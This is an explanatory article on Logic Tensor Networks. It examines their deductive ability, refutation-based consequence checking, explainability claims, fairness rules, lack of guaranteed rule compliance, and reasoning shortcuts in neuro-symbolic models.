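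The ranking is uncertain because these scores typically varied by about 0.05 from split to split, and Haufe and Stolzenburg chose the best fuzzy logic for each method after seeing the test results. Training left the language model unchanged and adjusted only how much each grade counted, using an ordinary classification loss instead of LTN's satisfaction score. The experiment shows that a fuzzy-logic layer can work about as well as the alternatives on this task, but it doesn't test whether LTN's training objective improves a language model.

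### Deduction is a different task

All these experiments tested whether a trained network gave correct answers about new cases. Deduction means working out what *must* be true if a set of facts and rules is true. In *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, Bianchi and Hitzler (2019) tested LTN on two small deductive problems that a conventional logic program can solve without error.

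The first used a tree of 25 categories. The facts linked each category only to the one directly above it, as in "cat is a subclass of feline". Under one rule, if a is a subclass of b and b is a subclass of c, then a is a subclass of c. Under the other two, nothing is a subclass of itself, and two categories can't be subclasses of each other. LTN had to find all the subclass pairs.

The best network satisfied the knowledge base to a degree of 0.99, but it found only 55 of the 81 true pairs and wrongly labelled 36 others as true. Its F1 was 0.64, or 0.51 without the pairs already given as facts. Its accuracy was 89%, but always answering "no" would have given 85%.

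This network computed "for all" as a plain average, so a rule can have high satisfaction despite many errors. For example, the chaining rule covers 15,625 triples of categories, so it can be true to degree 0.99 even if it fails completely for more than 100 of them.

In the second problem, LTN received 22 parent-child links among 17 people and had to infer who was an ancestor of whom. It scored 0.77 overall. On ancestors more distant than parents it scored 0.62, finding 22 true pairs but adding 25 false ones. When Bianchi and Hitzler added two more rules, one of them stating that a parent's parent is an ancestor, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.72. The original rules were enough to derive every true ancestor pair, so a logic program wouldn't have needed the extra ones. LTN's answers therefore depended on how the researchers wrote down the knowledge as well as on what it logically implied.

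These results are from the best settings tried with the original LTN software. A later version did slightly better. Training time rose steeply when predicates applied to more objects at once. With 30 objects and 30 predicates, training took 14 seconds for predicates about single objects, 150 seconds for pairs and about 6,500 seconds for triples.

One frequent mistake was to conclude that cats are a kind of bird. Bianchi and Hitzler suspected that the knowledge base was missing something, and indeed none of its facts or rules excludes this conclusion. A network can satisfy all of them and still give "cat is a subclass of bird" a high score, but a deduction has to hold in every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base.

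### Searching for a counterexample

Badreddine and colleagues define logical consequence using a threshold q, for instance 0.95. A formula follows from a knowledge base if it is true to at least degree q in every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base to at least degree q. There are usually infinitely many such groundings, so LTN can't check them one by one.

In their example, the question is whether "A or B" implies A. It doesn't, since B might be true when A is false. The grounding consists of two numbers, a and b, the degrees of truth of A and B, and the degree of truth of "A or B" is a + b − ab.

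The first approach is to train on "A or B" and then query A. The truth values of A and B, written a and b, both start at 0. The derivatives are 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b, so the two values rise together until both reach 1. All ten runs ended this way, with A true, which wrongly suggests that A follows from "A or B".

Different starting points could have exposed the mistake in this case. From a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, simple gradient ascent would stop near a = 0.38 and b = 1, where A is well below the threshold. But in a network with thousands of weights, a few random starts may easily miss the groundings that would expose such a mistake.

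The second approach, reasoning by refutation, looks for a counterexample directly. It tries to make A as false as possible while keeping "A or B" true, by minimizing

a + penalty

The penalty is 10 × (0.95 − s) while s, the degree of "A or B", is below 0.95, and it is almost flat and close to 0 above that. At the start, a and b are both 0 and the total is 9.5. Raising a reduces the total at a rate of 9 and raising b at a rate of 10, so the search raises both at first. Once "A or B" is nearly true, the penalty has little effect, and the search can lower a while b stays high. It ends at a = 0 and b = 1, where "A or B" is true and A is false.

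Anyone can verify this counterexample by putting the two numbers into the formula. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because gradient descent can stop in a dip near its starting point that isn't the lowest point, and miss a counterexample elsewhere. Badreddine and colleagues also replaced the exact penalty, which jumps at the threshold and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, with the smooth version, whose lowest point may not be the lowest point of the exact problem. They write that if the search finds no counterexample, the consequence is "assumed to hold true".

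A satisfiability solver of the kind Serafini used for matching categories would check whether "(A or B) and not A" can be true, and would find the same counterexample. If there were none, a complete solver could prove that by ruling out every combination of truth values.

Even a perfect search over groundings would sometimes disagree with classical logic, because LTN's "for all" allows exceptions. Suppose 999 people smoke to degree 1 and Carla to degree 0. With the usual exponent p = 2, "everyone smokes" is true to degree 0.968. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so by this definition "Carla smokes" does not follow from "everyone smokes".

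## Do logical rules make a neural network easier to understand and trust?

The people behind LTN expect it to provide explanations as well as accuracy. In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini write that logical rules in a recommendation system provide "a mechanism for explaining the recommendations". D'Avila Garcez promises the most in the abstract of his talk at a July 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, published in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues. He writes that a network's symbolic counterpart "provides explainability" and that experts can ask what-if questions and intervene in the network. He says the goal is to "eliminate hallucinations", the falsehoods that language models present as fact.

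These statements combine four claims: that people can read the rules, that they can query the trained network, that they can impose requirements on it, and that the network will then meet those requirements. Each claim needs its own test, because any of them can be true while the next is false.

### Reading the rules

Anyone who knows the notation can read a rule such as ∀x ¬(Blue(x) ∧ Orange(x)), "nothing is both blue and orange", and object to it before training starts. This is an advantage for an expert who has to approve a system, because nobody can read a table of weights that way.

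But the predicates in a rule are usually neural networks. Blue(x) may use thousands of weights to turn five measurements of a crab into a score, and the rule contains no information about how. The predicate's name doesn't help either, since training would give the same result if the programmer had called it P17. How strictly "for all" applies also depends on an exponent that isn't written in the rule.

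One way to interpret a network's hidden layers, which the rules alone don't explain, is to attach readable symbols to them. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, do this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activity of the neurons in one layer as input. They applied the probes to GoogLeNet, an existing image classifier. For each of four concepts (stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family), they collected 150 images that showed it and 150 that didn't, and trained a probe to tell the two sets apart. Each probe then served as a predicate in LTN. The method covers only concepts that someone has thought of, and a probe can pick up information that the classifier never uses.

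### Questioning the trained network

Truth queries give a more direct view of what a network has learned. Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate them on 200 crabs, each described by five body measurements. The network classifies each crab as blue or orange and as male or female. The knowledge base contains examples of each label and two rules: no crab is both blue and orange, and no crab is both male and female. It has no explicit negative examples, so only the two rules push any score down.

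During training, the researchers queried three formulas that were not in the knowledge base. "Every blue crab is not orange" rose toward true, while "every blue crab is orange" and "every blue crab is male" fell toward false.

The first of these results is a useful check that training worked, but the network didn't infer anything new. The query restates a trained rule with a stricter exponent. If a crab's scores for blue and orange are a and b, the trained rule "not both" has the degree of truth 1 − ab. The query "blue implies not orange" has the degree 1 − a + a(1 − b), which is also 1 − ab. The query about males is more informative, because no rule connects color with sex and the answer has to come from the data.

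Users also need to know how to interpret a statement's degree of truth. Suppose a quarter of the crabs are blue females and the network labels every crab correctly. "Every blue crab is male" fails for that quarter and holds for the rest, including the orange crabs, which satisfy it because they aren't blue. Its degree of truth is 0.75 with a plain average, 0.50 at p = 2 and 0.24 at p = 5, the setting used for queries. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might think this false statement was mostly true.

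Wagner and d'Avila Garcez put similar queries to GoogLeNet. "Every striped animal of the horse family is a zebra" had a degree of truth of 0.98 across 3,000 images. They then tried a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, and the network classified it as a zebra. To change this, they added the rule that a striped member of the horse family isn't a zebra unless it is black and white. Five iterations of further training raised the rule's degree of truth from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga then scored 0.08 for "zebra" and 0.97 for "striped and of the horse family".

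Here the user found a behavior, changed it and checked the effect, whereas most explanation methods reveal a fault but offer no way to correct it. However, the check on the quagga used a single picture.

A query can help test a suspected reason for a network's answer, but it still can't establish *why* the network gives that answer. *Beyond the black box* (Passerini, 2025) describes a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow around them, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. On those pictures, the statement "every wolf is in snow" would be true both for this network and for one that looked only at the animal. Pictures of dogs in snow would distinguish the two networks, but the user would first have to suspect that the snow mattered.

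Explanations of recommendations have the same problem. The systems that Rinaldi and Serafini mention use commonsense rules to make up for missing data about new users and products. A bookshop could explain a suggestion to a customer by showing such a rule, for instance that people who like one crime novel tend to like others. But other rules and the customer's past ratings also affect what the system recommends, so the rule can fit a recommendation without having caused it. A fair test would be to remove the rule, retrain the system and check whether the recommendation changes.

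### Imposing fairness

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, used LTN to bring a network closer to demographic parity, which means that the network makes favorable predictions equally often for each group of people. Their three data sets concern income, credit risk and recidivism (whether an offender will offend again).

They first trained a network without any fairness rule and queried its scores. To help spot unequal treatment, they used SHAP, a separate tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. They then used the network's scores to sort men and women into classes of similar risk. For each class, they added a rule that a woman in it defaults on a loan if and only if a man in it does, and trained the network further.

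Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the result met the fairness measures and kept state-of-the-art classification performance. According to the survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), LTN with fairness rules was more accurate than two other fair classifiers, one of them a neural network with fairness constraints in its loss. The rules may still have reduced accuracy, which can be measured by comparing the same network with and without them.

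The rule also requires less than its wording suggests. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez explain in their 2024 paper that if LTN computes "for all" as an average, the two groups should default equally often *on average*. If a class contains ten women and ten men and the network predicts default for three of each, the groups are equal no matter which three it picks. The classes also depend on the first network's scores. If that network overestimated the risk of lending to women, it may have put them in the wrong classes, and the rule then compares them with the wrong men.

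Fuzzy logic can add a side effect. Suppose the user spells out "if and only if" as two implications joined by "and". With LTN's product operators, the rule's degree of truth for two people with scores a and b is

(1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab)

Two people who both score 1 satisfy the rule completely. Two who both score 0.5 satisfy it only to degree 0.56, slightly more than the 0.50 for a pair with scores of 1 and 0.5. Training on this formula therefore rewards confident predictions as well as equal ones.

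Experts disagree about which definition of fairness is right, so it helps that LTN users can write a different definition without inventing a new training method. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) does this for the requirement that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

### Will the network obey?

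Some neuro-symbolic methods guarantee that a model satisfies its constraints, but standard LTN doesn't. Heilmann and colleagues' description of the constraints in neuro-symbolic models as "often guaranteed to be satisfied" therefore doesn't apply to it. Training in LTN only raises a score, which can be high despite many violations, as it was in Bianchi and Hitzler's test with categories. Merging the rules into one number makes violations even harder to see. If nine rules are completely true and the tenth is true only to degree 0.7, the satisfaction of the whole knowledge base is 0.91.

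LTN can return a separate degree of truth for every rule and every example, so a careful user can look beyond the total and easily find the violations. This doesn't let anyone inspect cases that the network has yet to meet, whereas a machine-checked proof establishes its statement for every case the statement covers, including those nobody has tried.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the limit in their 2024 paper and propose keeping symbolic reasoning alongside the network. They conjecture that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what the network can generalize to, which they say still needs to be proved.

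Passerini describes two other ways to control a network more firmly. Formal verification can prove that a network's output stays within a certain range when its input varies, but the computation is practical only for small networks. The other way is to have a network recognize road signs and pedestrians, and use explicit rules to decide how to act. A program can follow those rules every time, but it applies them to whatever the network has recognized, so the car won't stop for a pedestrian the network misses.

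### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can also predict every label correctly while getting its concepts systematically wrong. Suppose each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and a network learns from pairs of images labeled only by whether exactly one image in the pair shows a 1. The table shows what happens if the network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network sees | Its answer |
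|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 | no |

The network has learned a reasoning shortcut: it gives the correct answer for every pair even though it misidentifies every image. It satisfies the rule perfectly, and more training pairs won't help because the table already contains all the combinations.

For years, researchers paid little attention to the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes a loose consensus that the rules ensure good concepts and that any trouble with the concepts is a "learning artifact". Marconato, Vergari and colleagues challenged this view with a general analysis in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Most of them work at the University of Trento, in the same city as FBK.

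They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Their analysis also gives a way of counting the shortcuts. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as (0, 1), and let α be a fixed way of replacing each combination with another. A replacement fits the labels if

rule(α(g)) = rule(g)

for every combination g in the training data. One of the replacements that pass this test is the correct reading, which changes nothing, and all the rest are shortcuts. In the example with two images, each of the four combinations can turn into either of the two that have the same label. That makes 2⁴ = 16 replacements, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately, only the correct reading and the swap remain.

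Marconato and colleagues tested LTN, DeepProbLog and a third method, the semantic loss, on two tasks whose training data included every combination. One task was digit addition, and the other was determining whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s. For each method, they trained models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. All 30 LTN models had taken shortcuts on both tasks, and the other two methods did little better. When the researchers changed the models to process each bit or digit independently, none took a shortcut.

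This helps to explain why LTN could learn digits from their sums in the experiment by Badreddine and colleagues, whose network read one image at a time. But whether this remedy works depends on the rule. When the label is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a shared network that swaps 0 and 1 gets every label wrong with three bits, so training corrects it. The same swap leaves every label right with two bits, so training does not correct it.

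Reading each digit separately also fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. Marconato and colleagues trained LTN on sums using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. A network can then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sum right, since 4 + 8, for example, equals 3 + 9. The table shows LTN's F1 scores (0 to 100) with and without several remedies.

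| Addition to the training | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Spreading predictions across all digits | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some concepts | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Spreading predictions and labels for some concepts | 98.2 | 98.6 |

Without any correction, LTN misidentified nearly all the digits even though it got nearly all the sums right. Labeling some of the concepts directly had no effect on its own. It worked only when combined with pressure on the network to use all ten digits about equally often, which would be a bad assumption in a task where some concepts are rare.

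Training on several tasks at once can also work. In another test, Marconato and colleagues used just three pairs of digits. LTN's F1 on the digits was 0.0 when it learned from sums and 78.1 when it learned from products, where it never recognized one of the digits. When it learned from both, it scored 98.3. The second task removes the ambiguity of the first, since 4 + 8 equals 3 + 9 but 4 × 8 doesn't equal 3 × 9. However, it is difficult to find a second task that uses the same concepts.

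Guaranteed compliance with the rules doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers chose DeepProbLog for a test on real driving scenes because it was the only one of the three methods that offers this guarantee. Its F1 was 71.4 on what the car should do but only 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind the decision, such as whether the road was clear. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Bad concepts do the most harm when someone reuses them. Marconato and colleagues imagine a car that correctly stops for pedestrians, but only because its network mistakes them for red lights. If an ambulance uses the same network with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will fail to stop for pedestrians.

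Accuracy on the labels can't reveal a shortcut, so someone has to compare the learned concepts with the true ones. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides test tasks for this. Comparing several training runs takes less work and can also warn of a shortcut. In the two-image example, if some runs ended with the correct reading and others with the swap, the disagreement would show that the labels don't determine the meaning of "1". It wouldn't show which runs are right, and if all the runs made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to detect.

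Wagner and d'Avila Garcez discuss reasoning shortcuts in their 2024 paper and expect a person who queries and corrects the network to reduce the risk. Whether this works depends on the query. If the user asks only how true the "exactly one" rule is, the swapped network gets a perfect score. If the user picks an image and asks whether it shows a 1, the mistake is obvious. The user catches it by looking at the image, which amounts to supplying a concept label. This is much harder for a concept like credit risk than for a digit, because nobody can check credit risk by looking.
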